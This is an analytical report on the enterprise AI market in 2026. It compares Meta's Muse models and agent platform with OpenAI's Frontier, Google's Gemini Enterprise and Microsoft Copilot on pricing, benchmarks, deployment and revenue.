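Artificial Analysis often revises the index, so scores are comparable only within one version. On the version in use on 2 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Spark 1.3 above 60 and found that no model scoring 59 or more cost less per task. Spark 1.3 now scores 37. Comparing its September score with Wonder's 44 would lead readers to conclude wrongly that Wonder was worse than the older Spark 1.3.

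Meta's own claims are more favorable. When it launched Wonder, it claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, and SnipVote's summary describes benchmarks that put the model about level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These claims and the index can both be accurate, because vendors choose which tests to publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then. But the index is better evidence for a buyer, because Meta didn't choose the tests in it.

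Meta published Ember's results beside those of two small competitors, Luna and Haiku. On a test of complete business workflows, Ember scored 37.8, Luna 20.2 and Haiku 13.9. Ember also led on a test of operating desktop programs, where it scored 69.5 with credit for partly finished tasks but only 33.8 when tasks had to be finished completely, so a business that leaves such work to Ember should expect to check it. Haiku beat Ember by 34.9 to 27.2 on a test of whether code is good enough for a real project to accept.

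Artificial Analysis tested the version of Wonder that Meta sells through the API. Wonder Full may be considerably better, so the score of 44 could understate what Meta can build. But that score is still the relevant one for a company that wants to put Meta's best available model into its own software.

Meta named Box, Oracle and Cloudflare among the companies that tried Ember before its release. Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, reported that Ember could compare a contract clause by clause with a company's negotiating rules and reach the right overall risk rating. Meta selected these endorsements, but they show that it hopes to win repetitive work that an employee can easily check.

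### The cost of a million queries

A million of the retailer's product searches use 3 billion input tokens and 500 million output tokens. They cost $550 on Ember ($300 for input and $250 for output) and $22,000 on Wonder.

The example uses Claude Fable 5.2 to represent a leading competitor. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* (2026) put the output price of an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million tokens in July. If Fable 5.2 costs the same and its input price is a fifth of its output price, as with Ember and Wonder, the million queries would cost $55,000, a hundred times as much as on Ember.

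These totals assume that each model generates the same number of tokens, which is unlikely if one reasons for longer than the others. Every extra 500 hidden reasoning tokens per query would add $250 to the bill for Ember, $10,000 for Wonder and $25,000 for Fable.

Wrong answers cost money too. This example uses invented failure rates of 6% of queries for Ember, 4% for Wonder and 2% for Fable, because nobody can derive the real rates from the index. A failed search might cost the retailer an average of 50 cents if most shoppers try again and a few leave. A wrong answer about a refund might cost $5, or ten minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour.

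| Model | Token bill | Failed answers | Total at 50 cents per failure | Total at $5 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $550 | 60,000 | $30,550 | $300,550 |
| Muse Wonder | $22,000 | 40,000 | $42,000 | $222,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $55,000 | 20,000 | $65,000 | $155,000 |

Ember is the cheapest when each failure costs 50 cents, and by far the most expensive when each one costs $5. Wonder costs $21,450 more than Ember and prevents 20,000 failures, so it is worth the extra money only if a failure costs more than $1.07. Fable costs $33,000 more than Wonder and prevents another 20,000 failures, so it is worth the extra money only if a failure costs more than $1.65. Wonder is therefore the best choice only when a failure costs between $1.07 and $1.65.

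The result depends heavily on the failure rates. At $5 per failure, Ember still costs less overall than Wonder if its failure rate is less than 0.429 percentage points higher. A gap that small is plausible for questions about opening hours or sizes, which almost any current model can answer, but much less likely for a dispute over a damaged parcel. The retailer could measure the gap by giving each model a few thousand old queries and having employees mark the answers.

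In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), the financial data company PitchBook did a similar calculation for longer agent tasks. It calculated that Claude Opus 4.8 completes a typical business task for about $2.56, while the cheapest model costs $5.83 once the time people spend on its failures is included. PitchBook therefore calls the price war "a trap". Its figures come from the third quarter, before Ember, and also depend on the hourly cost of human time.

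The retailer could also split its queries between the two models. If Ember handled the easiest 80% and Fable the rest, the token bill would be $11,440. A company that can reliably tell easy queries from hard ones gets most of the savings this way and avoids most of the costly mistakes. Meta would receive only $440 of that bill, even though Ember would handle 80% of the queries.

### From free Llama weights to paid models

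Meta used to give away its Llama models by publishing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which people need to run it.

That changed with the first Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta kept the weights private and offered the model only to selected developers and through its own app and website. VentureBeat's *Goodbye, Llama* asked whether Llama would continue, and a spokesperson replied that current Llama models "will continue to be available as open source", without saying whether Meta would release new ones. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*, the first Spark did well on health questions and images but was weaker at coding and agent tasks, the work that business customers pay most for.

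Meta began charging for access to its Muse models in July. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zuckerberg called other labs' pricing "very extreme". The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic* predicted that both companies would take notice. PitchBook thinks Meta sells Spark near or below cost, which a company with advertising revenue can afford to do for longer than one that mainly sells AI.

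Meta has since started to publish some weights again. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private use on a company's own machines. It is far weaker than the models Meta sells, and scores 6 on the current index according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*.

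Meta followed with a more substantial release, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. It is the earlier Spark 1.2 under another name, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This makes it faster to run, but all 816 billion still have to fit in memory. Even heavily compressed, they take up about 400 gigabytes, so most companies would rent a server or pay somebody else to run the model. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that customers can also get the weights through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

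Meta appears to have decided to give away older or smaller models and charge for its best ones. It has not released the weights of Spark 1.3 or Ember, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company wants to keep Wonder proprietary. A developer who starts with a free Muse model can later move to a paid one with few changes, but releasing weights also lets other companies compete with Meta. The day after Spark Open's release, ModelIndex's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five other companies selling access to it, all at the same price Meta charges for Spark. Unless Meta's license prevents it, any of them could cut that price.

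### Competition from other open-weight models

Meta also has to compete on price with other developers who publish their models' weights. Any company with enough servers can sell access to such a model, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, recorded in August that the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens for V4 Flash. At those rates the retailer's million queries would cost $555, almost exactly the same as on Ember. Meta has therefore already priced its cheapest model about level with Chinese competition, and would probably lose customers if it raised the price much.

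Small open models are also improving quickly. Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 52 on an earlier version of the index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen has 27 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Muse Glimmer. But open weights don't always make a model cheaper to use. In September, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 cost 68 cents per index task. Spark 1.3, which has a medium-high price per token, cost 55 cents per task and scored slightly higher.

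Few companies would save money by running a small model themselves. The rented server in the first section costs $210,240 a year, which would pay for more than a million queries a day on Ember, while the hypothetical retailer has only 50,000 a day. Its best reason to run its own model would be to keep customers' data on machines it controls.

Many developers are content with models that aren't the best available. Tunguz's *Model Release Exhaustion* found in August that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, went to models below the state of the art. The six most popular delivered about 77% of the leading models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and probably care more about price than a bank does. They are natural customers for Ember, but Meta could lose them within a day to a slightly cheaper model.

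American and European companies also publish weights, which matters to buyers who don't want a Chinese model. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in October and published its weights later that month. Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. Amazon released Ergo, also with open weights, on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

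These models put the most pressure on Spark and Wonder. A customer who mainly wants a low price can choose among Ember, DeepSeek and Ergo, while one for whom mistakes would be serious has good reason to pay for Fable. To charge $20 per million output tokens for Wonder, Meta needs customers for whom Wonder works clearly better than the cheap models and nearly as well as the best.

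## OpenAI's Frontier platform and its business sales

OpenAI launched Frontier on 5 February 2026, almost eight months before Meta Enterprise Platform. Large organisations use the platform to build AI agents, decide what they may do and check their work. It offers the kind of central control that the Muse agent still lacks. OpenAI already sold ChatGPT seats and access to its models. ChatAI's *OpenAI Launches Frontier, a New Platform to Deploy AI Agents Inside Enterprises* describes Frontier as an addition to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's subscription for large companies.

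### The four parts of Frontier

OpenAI (2026) argued that companies were introducing agents one at a time, each without access to the information the others had. Frontier's first part, Business Context, connects a company's data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications so that every agent can use them. OpenAI calls this a semantic layer, which usually means a common set of definitions for databases that different teams built separately. If the sales database counts everyone with an account as a customer and the billing database counts only people who have paid, an agent that reads both needs the definition that applies to each.

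The second part, Agent Execution, gives agents a place to work with files, run code and use other programs. A company can run the agents on its own machines, in its cloud account or on OpenAI's servers. The agents also build up memories of earlier work, but OpenAI didn't explain in the launch post how a company would find and correct errors in them.

Evaluation and optimization tools measure the agents' results and show managers what is working.

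Frontier's security controls give each agent its own identity and permissions, and log what it does. An agent without an identity often uses an employee's login, so it can open everything that employee can, and its actions look like the employee's in the records. If the agent has its own identity, the IT department can limit it to one task, trace its mistakes and switch it off without locking anybody out. In *Management for Agents*, DeepLearning.AI compared the platform to what managers need to know about their staff: how they work, what resources they need and what they accomplish.

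### An agent for insurance claims

The insurer State Farm was one of Frontier's first customers, but OpenAI has published few details of State Farm's AI agents. This example uses an invented insurer that gets 200 water damage claims a day. The example combines Frontier's parts with the procedure OpenAI (2026) described for Presence, a later product whose suggested uses include insurance claims.

The insurer starts by giving the agent one job, checking each claim and proposing a payment. Engineers connect the agent to the policy database, the claims system, a list of repair prices and the claims manual. It has permission to read these and write a proposal, but not to change a customer's bank details. The claims manager requires an employee to approve every payment and handle any suspected fraud.

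Before launch, the insurer tests the agent on claims its staff have already settled. Automated graders check whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed the policy, used its tools correctly and passed difficult cases to a person. An agent that proposed the right amount without checking the policy's exclusions would fail, because it might be wrong next time.

In daily use, a customer sends photos of a stained ceiling and a plumber's invoice for $640. The agent finds her policy, confirms that it covers burst pipes, compares the invoice with the price list, subtracts her $200 deductible and proposes paying $440. After an employee reviews the documents and approves the proposal, the payment system sends the money.

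Suppose the insurer's employees keep correcting proposals in which the agent rejected a plumber's emergency fee. Under the Presence procedure, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examines these cases and suggests a change, such as a clearer instruction about emergency fees. Staff then test the new version against the one in use and decide whether to release it, so they can reject a change that would make the agent worse.

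The insurer can also use the test results to decide how much freedom to give the agent. Suppose 120 of the 200 claims are for less than $1,000, and an employee paid $30 an hour takes ten minutes to check each one. The checks cost $5 each, or $600 a day. If the agent gets 2% of these claims wrong, at an average cost of $300, its mistakes would cost $720 a day without the checks, so the insurer should keep them as long as employees catch nearly all the mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, the mistakes would cost only $360 a day, and the insurer could save $240 a day by letting the agent pay small claims itself. The insurer would need to grade around a thousand claims to tell those two rates apart with much confidence. It would also have to consider customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because their losses don't appear in its accounts.

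### Agents from other companies

Frontier can also manage agents that customers have built themselves or bought from OpenAI's competitors. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, explained why by describing her time running the grocery delivery company Instacart. According to Fortune (2026), she said Instacart had to assess hundreds of software vendors and spend months connecting the tools it chose, which still couldn't work with one another.

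OpenAI also has commercial reasons to let Frontier work with other vendors' agents. Many large companies already have agents from several vendors and would refuse a platform that made them start again. Once such a company adopts Frontier, its data connections, permissions and test results build up there. Developers can switch models quite easily, as Meta's own API shows, but moving dozens of connections and permissions to another platform could take months. OpenAI might therefore keep a customer even when a competitor has a better model.

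Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* also argues that OpenAI has to sell more than models, but calls Frontier "yet another agent builder and control tower tool". Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, has similar ambitions for its Agentforce platform. TechInformed quotes a Salesforce executive describing it as an "operating system for humans and agents". A company is unlikely to want two such systems, and some may hesitate to let one agent vendor supervise its competitors' agents.

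OpenAI's partners have a similar reason for caution. OpenAI recruited six younger AI companies (Abridge, Ambience, Clay, Decagon, Harvey and Sierra) to build on Frontier and help it learn what customers need. Decagon and Sierra sell customer-service agents. In July, less than six months later, OpenAI launched Presence, which does the same kind of work.

### OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers

OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers with Frontier. In May 2026 it created a separate business for this, the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and majority-owns. A typical project begins with a study of where AI could help most, according to OpenAI's launch announcement (2026). The engineers and the customer's managers then choose a few processes to work on. The engineers build the systems inside the organisation, connect them to its data and controls, test them and put them into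 use. They also tell OpenAI's researchers where the models fall short, which can help improve later models.

OpenAI's Deployment Company started with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, including investment firms and consultancies. OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, and then Northslope in July. The second deal brought the total to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

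The fees alone would hardly justify that investment. At $40,000 a month each, the rate from the first section's example, 300 engineers would bring in $144 million a year, about 0.3% of the company's annualised revenue of about $50 billion. The larger return would come from customers' later use of its models.

The partners also bring customers. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and a private equity firm can push the companies it owns to try a supplier. Meta has forward-deployed engineers in Enterprise Solutions but does not appear to have a comparable network of investors. The arrangement is more awkward for consultancies such as McKinsey and Capgemini, because they are investing in a company that does some of the work they sell.

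### Customers and the gains OpenAI reports

In February, OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber as early adopters. It said dozens of existing customers had piloted the approach, including the bank BBVA, the network equipment maker Cisco and the phone company T-Mobile.

HP is now using Frontier in customer service, software development and employees' daily work, Abdullahi (2026) reported on 30 June in *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations*. HP also plans to use Frontier with a platform that collects data from the devices it manages. In November, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI and the Emirati AI company G42. ADNOC says it will be the first energy company to use Frontier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*.

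These are well-known customers, but OpenAI attributes its most impressive results to companies it doesn't name:

- A manufacturer cut the time it spent on optimizing production from six weeks to one day.
- An investment company gave its salespeople over 90% more time with customers.
- An energy producer raised output by up to 5%, which brought in more than $1 billion in extra revenue.
- A technology company saved 1,500 hours a month in product development, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026).

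All four are OpenAI's own claims, and outsiders can't check them without knowing who the customers are. The fourth is also smaller than it sounds, because 1,500 hours is the work of about nine full-time employees. The energy result probably didn't come from Frontier. OpenAI presented it the day Frontier launched, as an example from several years of work with businesses, and nine months later ADNOC claimed to be the platform's first energy customer.

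OpenAI also described a company whose hardware tests had failed millions of times. Agents cut the time to find the cause of a failure from about four hours to a few minutes, and saved engineers thousands of hours a year. Those figures are consistent only if the engineers had been investigating a small fraction of the failures. The agents may be more useful for the failures nobody had time to examine, but OpenAI gave no figure for this benefit.

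OpenAI published results from its own use of Presence. The agent answers the company's English-language support line and resolves 75% of calls without a person's help. BBVA, SoftBank and IAG were still exploring or testing Presence when it launched in July. SoftBank's Japanese telecoms business and BBVA are also investors in the Deployment Company, so their interest is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a company with no stake in it.

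### Products, prices and customer numbers by December 2026

OpenAI added several products for companies after Frontier. On 9 July, the day Meta opened its API to the public, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a tool that automates business tasks, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows*. Companies can also set up shared agents in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that, by default, these agents need a person's approval before they change anything in another program.

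OpenAI followed with Presence, a product for phone and chat agents, on 22 July. In September it released a service that runs developers' agents for them. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes agents that can work for days and split up large jobs. At its developer conference on 29 September, the day after Meta launched its platform, OpenAI introduced agents called Dots that take on continuing responsibilities, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

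Companies still can't sign up on their own for the most advanced of these products. OpenAI opened Frontier to a limited set of customers in February and promised wider access within months. In mid-November, its product page still listed no price and offered Frontier together with the Deployment Company's engineers. Presence is open only to eligible large customers, and OpenAI's engineers or selected partners must set it up. According to OpenAI's help page for Presence, each deployment has its own price and service terms. This arrangement suits an insurer with complicated systems, but buyers can't compare OpenAI's price with a competitor's until they have talked to the sales team.

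OpenAI does not appear to have published how many customers Frontier has. In November 2025 it reported one million business customers and more than 7 million business seats for ChatGPT, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Unveils Enterprise Platform 'Frontier' to Attract More Business Users*. That is an average of about seven seats per customer, so most customers must be small or use few seats. In May 2026 OpenAI still put the number of businesses at "more than one million". Meta gives almost the same figure for its agent, but it was counting companies that had used a free chatbot.

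### Revenue from businesses

Early in 2026, business customers brought in about 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, expected that share to reach about half by the end of the year. On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had already passed half, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026). Six days later, Friar said in an interview that business and consumer customers each brought in about half, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

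She also said that business revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's total revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion over the same period. If half of the $10 billion came from businesses, their spending rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and made up about 75% of the growth. Consumer revenue would have risen from $4.2 billion to $5 billion. These are estimates from rounded figures, but they imply a business share of 37% in the second quarter, close to the 40% that Friar gave early in the year.

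It is much less clear how much of this growth came from Frontier. Friar credited coding, cybersecurity products and Dots. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) likewise describes a sales effort built around the coding agent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also attributes the growth to new models and aggressive price cuts. Meta should find this discouraging, because programmers had made little public use of Muse Code by October and a competitor already cutting prices is harder to undercut.

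OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, roughly 20% below its internal expectations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Forlini cites a Wall Street Journal report that partly blames the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Customers had not increased their spending, according to Landymore's (2026) account of the same report in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

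Annualised revenue is an unreliable measure of a business that charges by use. Landymore reports that OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a projection based on customers' recent usage, so a few busy or quiet weeks can change the figure considerably. OpenAI hasn't published how its revenue was split between businesses and consumers in October and November, so business sales may have kept growing while consumer revenue fell, or both may have stalled.

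OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. But Forlini reports that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use $45 billion in cash this year. At that rate the money would last almost three years, so Meta can't count on OpenAI having to raise its prices soon.

### Frontier compared with Meta's products

The table compares Frontier with Meta's agents, and includes Presence where it adds something. "Not disclosed" means Meta does not appear to have announced the function, though it may still be developing it.

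| Function | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Company data shared by all agents | Business Context | Not disclosed; each Business Agent has its own facts and connectors |
| Links to outside systems | Has, through open standards | Has, but without MCP so far |
| Identity and permissions set by the company | Has, for each agent | Partly; a company chooses Business Agent's tools, but each user controls their own Muse agent |
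| Choice of where agents run | Customer's machines, its cloud or OpenAI's servers | Not disclosed |
| Tests before launch | Simulations and automated graders | Partly; test messages and a trial with up to 20 phone numbers |
| Improvement from daily use | Suggested changes that staff test and approve | Not disclosed, beyond tools for measurement |
| Logs for the whole company | Has | Not disclosed; users see their own Muse agent's record |
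| Management of other vendors' agents | Has | Not disclosed; WhatsApp only delivers their messages |
| Forward-deployed engineers | Hundreds | Has; number not disclosed |
| Use by banks | BBVA has piloted Frontier | Lacks; Business Agent excludes finance |
| Agent on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Not a listed feature of Frontier or Presence | Has |
| Set-up by a small business without engineers | Lacks | Has, in some markets |
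| Published price | Lacks | Has for Business Agent, but not for a company version of the Muse agent |

Meta's largest gap is in central control of agents for office work. It has the engineers to build this, and Desai should know what IT departments expect. Meta will need longer to gain experience with customers' old systems, and OpenAI has bought two firms to get more of that experience.

Meta and OpenAI are more evenly matched in customer service. The 2,000-person retailer can already work out what Meta's agent would cost on WhatsApp and try it on a small scale. To use Presence, the retailer would have to qualify as a customer, negotiate a price and wait for OpenAI's engineers or a partner to set it up. Presence may be worth the trouble if the agent must also answer the phone and handle complicated refunds. It isn't an option for a bakery that wants to take cake orders on WhatsApp.

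## Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as sellers of business AI

Google and Microsoft often already hold the email, documents and databases of the companies they sell AI to. The 2,000-person retailer from the earlier sections very likely does its office work in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, and may also rent servers from Google or Microsoft. Either company can add agents to the products the retailer already uses, while Meta would have to connect its agents from outside. Like Meta, Anthropic has no office software or cloud business, so it reaches many customers through companies that have them.

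### Gemini in Google Workspace and Google Cloud

Gemini is the name of Google's family of AI models and of its assistant. The simplest way for a company to get it is Google Workspace, the subscription that includes Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Calendar. The business plans include Gemini and cost $7, $14 or $22 per user per month on a yearly contract, according to Google Workspace's price list. The cheapest plan has Gemini in Gmail, and the middle plan adds it to Docs and Meet, Google's video-calling program. A firm with 50 employees would pay $8,400 a year for the middle plan, which also covers email and storage, so its staff can try the AI without anyone approving a new purchase.

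Gemini Enterprise is a separate subscription that also works with other companies' programs. Employees can get answers drawn from Google Drive, Microsoft's SharePoint and the project-tracking program Jira, and can use agents that Google, its partners or their own colleagues have built. Thurrott's *Google Announces Gemini Enterprise* gave launch prices of $21 per user per month for the small-business edition and at least $30 for the larger ones. A January 2026 price list from Google Cloud (2026) for the British public sector gives higher prices of $25 for Business, $35 for Standard and $60 for Plus, with no discount for large orders. Private companies may pay different prices.

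The same list has editions for frontline staff at $7 and $15 a month. Seats for all 2,000 of the retailer's staff would cost $720,000 a year at the $30 used in the first section. Buying Standard seats for the 400 office workers and $15 seats for the 1,600 people in shops and warehouses would cost $456,000 a year. Google Cloud says frontline staff can use agents their employer gives them but can't upload their own skills. Google sells frontline seats only to companies with at least 150 users on Standard or Plus.

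Developers build agents on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which was called Vertex AI until April 2026. It offers more than 200 models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026). Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026) describes Google merging Agentspace, its model registry and many other tools into the platform as customers moved from asking whether they could build an agent to asking how to manage thousands of them. OpenAI's Frontier also addresses the problem of managing agents at that scale.

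On 8 October, ten days after Meta launched its enterprise business, Google introduced an agent much closer to the Muse agent. Employees give the Gemini agent a goal and come back later for the finished work. Dotson (2026) reported in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work* that it remembers earlier tasks and runs inside Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Slack. It can also create smaller agents, each with its own identity and company email address, that see only what employees share with them. Google designed the agent for employers from the start, but at launch only business customers in a private preview could use it, according to Sood (2026) in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*.

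Google has also had to deal with unpredictable agent bills. In August it let customers with fixed seats pay for extra use, so that an agent doesn't stop halfway through a task when it reaches its quota. Kelly (2026) reported in *Google targets AI cost efficiency with new FinOps features for Gemini Enterprise* that companies could also set hard monthly spending caps for each project and get cheaper tokens by committing to a level of spending.

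### Google Cloud's results

Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). These figures cover much more than business AI, including storage, databases, security software and Workspace. This year Google Cloud has also begun selling complete systems built around TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, for customers' own data centers. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, said those sales contributed meaningfully to growth, but that growth was very strong without them.

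Google is less open about how many people pay for Gemini Enterprise. Alphabet said in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that paid monthly users had grown 40% in one quarter, but didn't give the starting number. In October Kurian said that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used the product. Customers who had used it a year earlier were spending more than four times as much.

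He also said that more than 2,600 customers had each used at least 100 billion tokens over the past year, and that about 75 of them had used at least 10 trillion. At a hypothetical average price of $1 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $100,000 and 10 trillion would cost $10 million. The retailer's website, with 50,000 searches a day, uses about 64 billion tokens a year, so it would fall short of the first group. Google evidently has thousands of customers that use AI in their daily operations, and Meta has yet to show that it does too.

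### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, has more than 450 million users at companies and other organisations. Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an AI assistant to these programs. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft combined its chat function with Cowork, Autopilot and Code in a single product in the quarter that ended in September.

Copilot had 30 million paid seats in July 2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication about Microsoft's products and licensing, calculated that about 7% of Microsoft 365's commercial users had one. The list price is $30 a month, but many customers get 20% to 40% off. The seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year if everyone paid the list price, and about $6.5 billion if everyone got 40% off. Copilot's seats therefore probably bring in between a third and a half as much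 as OpenAI's revenue from businesses, at its third-quarter rate of roughly $5 billion a quarter.

In October, Microsoft gave growth rates instead of updating the seat count. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that chief executive Satya Nadella said daily users had risen nearly 50% over the quarter. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold in a year. Microsoft also said it had millions of paid seats for E7, a new bundle of Copilot, security software, a system for managing agents and the main Microsoft 365 programs. Bundling makes it harder to tell how many companies would pay for Copilot alone, but it makes Copilot easier to sell because the customer signs for everything at once.

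The published seat prices of the two companies compare as follows:

| Product | Price per user per month | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace business plans | $7, $14 or $22 | Email and office programs with Gemini |
| Gemini Enterprise Business | $25 | Search and agents across company data, for up to 500 users |
| Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus | $35 and $60 | The same for larger companies, with more storage and controls |
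| Gemini Enterprise for frontline staff | $7 or $15 | Agents that the employer provides |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30, often less 20–40% | AI added to a Microsoft 365 subscription |

Microsoft also charges for use beyond what a seat covers. The number of Copilot customers using this option grew by more than 75% in the quarter. From 1 December Microsoft turned it on by default for Copilot Business, its version for companies with up to 300 seats, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. A small company that wants a fixed bill needs the limit set to zero.

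### Microsoft's tools for building and managing agents

Developers build agents in Microsoft Foundry, where they choose a model and connect it to their company's data. Fabric stores and processes that data, and Work IQ gives agents and Copilot context about the organisation. In July, tens of thousands of customers, including nearly 90% of the Fortune 500, were using Foundry, Fabric and Work IQ to give agents information about their business, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*.

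Agent 365, Microsoft's closest equivalent to Frontier, gives IT departments one place to register and supervise their company's agents. Two months after its launch, it had nearly 40 million agents from tens of thousands of companies, an average of at least 400 each. Few companies can have 400 agents doing important work, so the count presumably includes many small or abandoned ones. Still, IT departments already seem to have trouble managing their agents, and many seem to have turned to Microsoft for help.

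Like OpenAI and Meta, Microsoft has forward-deployed engineers, who work in a division called Frontier Co. that is unrelated to OpenAI's similarly named product. Microsoft also has about 500,000 partners worldwide, many of them local firms that sell and install its software. A company with 80 employees may never speak to anyone at Microsoft because one of these firms looks after its computers. Meta has partners too, such as 360dialog, but the ones that know its business products best specialise in messaging.

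All of this runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure's revenue grew 48% in the quarter (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*), to about $33.2 billion (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*). Microsoft's commercial customers had also signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue. Not all of that is for AI, and part of it comes from AI developers that rent servers, but it means Microsoft has agreements with many companies that Desai's team will try to sign.

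### A sales reply drafted from company email

Suppose the retailer uses Microsoft 365 and has a small team that sells raincoats to other businesses. A hotel chain emails one of the saleswomen to ask for 300 staff coats at last year's price, delivered by 1 March. She asks Copilot to draft a reply.

The agent first looks for last year's quote, which is attached to an email in her mailbox, and this year's price list, which is in a shared SharePoint folder. Microsoft stores and indexes both, so the agent can search them immediately. It finds that the hotel paid $38 a coat last year and that the price has since risen to $41, with 5% off for orders of 250 or more.

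When a saleswoman signs in to Outlook with her company login, an AI agent uses the same login to identify whose files to search. She doesn't need a new account or password. If she leaves the company, the IT department closes her account and the agent loses its access too.

Permissions determine which of those files the model can read. The sales team can open the price list, but only the finance department can open the spreadsheet of what each coat costs to make. The search leaves that spreadsheet out because she can't open it, so the model can't reveal the retailer's margin to the hotel by mistake. Google applies the same rule in Gemini Enterprise, even to files in other companies' systems, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise frequently asked questions*. The rule doesn't protect files whose permissions are too loose. Many companies have old folders that everyone can open because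 nobody thought to restrict them, and an agent will find things there that no employee would have looked for.

The retailer's security team approved Microsoft years ago, when the retailer moved its email there. The team should still ask how the AI uses data and where the model runs, but it already knows how Microsoft stores and encrypts files and reports a breach. The lawyers have less to do because the contract already covers liability, data protection and support. The purchasing department adds the seats to an existing order.

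Copilot's draft offers the 300 coats at $38.95 each. The saleswoman changes a sentence, checks the delivery date with the warehouse and sends it.

Making the same purchase from a new vendor brings the buyer extra costs that are largely fixed. As an invented example, suppose the retailer's staff spend 200 hours on a new vendor's security review, contract and connections, at $75 an hour. That costs $15,000 whether the company buys ten seats or a thousand. Spread over the first year, it adds $3.13 a month to each of 400 seats, which a lower price could easily offset. But it adds $25 a month to each of 50 seats, almost as much as Copilot's list price. The existing supplier therefore has its greatest advantage in small trials, and many companies start with one.

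### What Meta would need to draft the same reply

To do this job at the retailer, Meta would need:

- **The mailbox.** The Muse agent can already connect to a user's email, but many companies block outside programs until an administrator approves them.
- **Shared files and their permissions.** Meta would have to respect the access rules for every document, including changes when people join, leave or move to another department.
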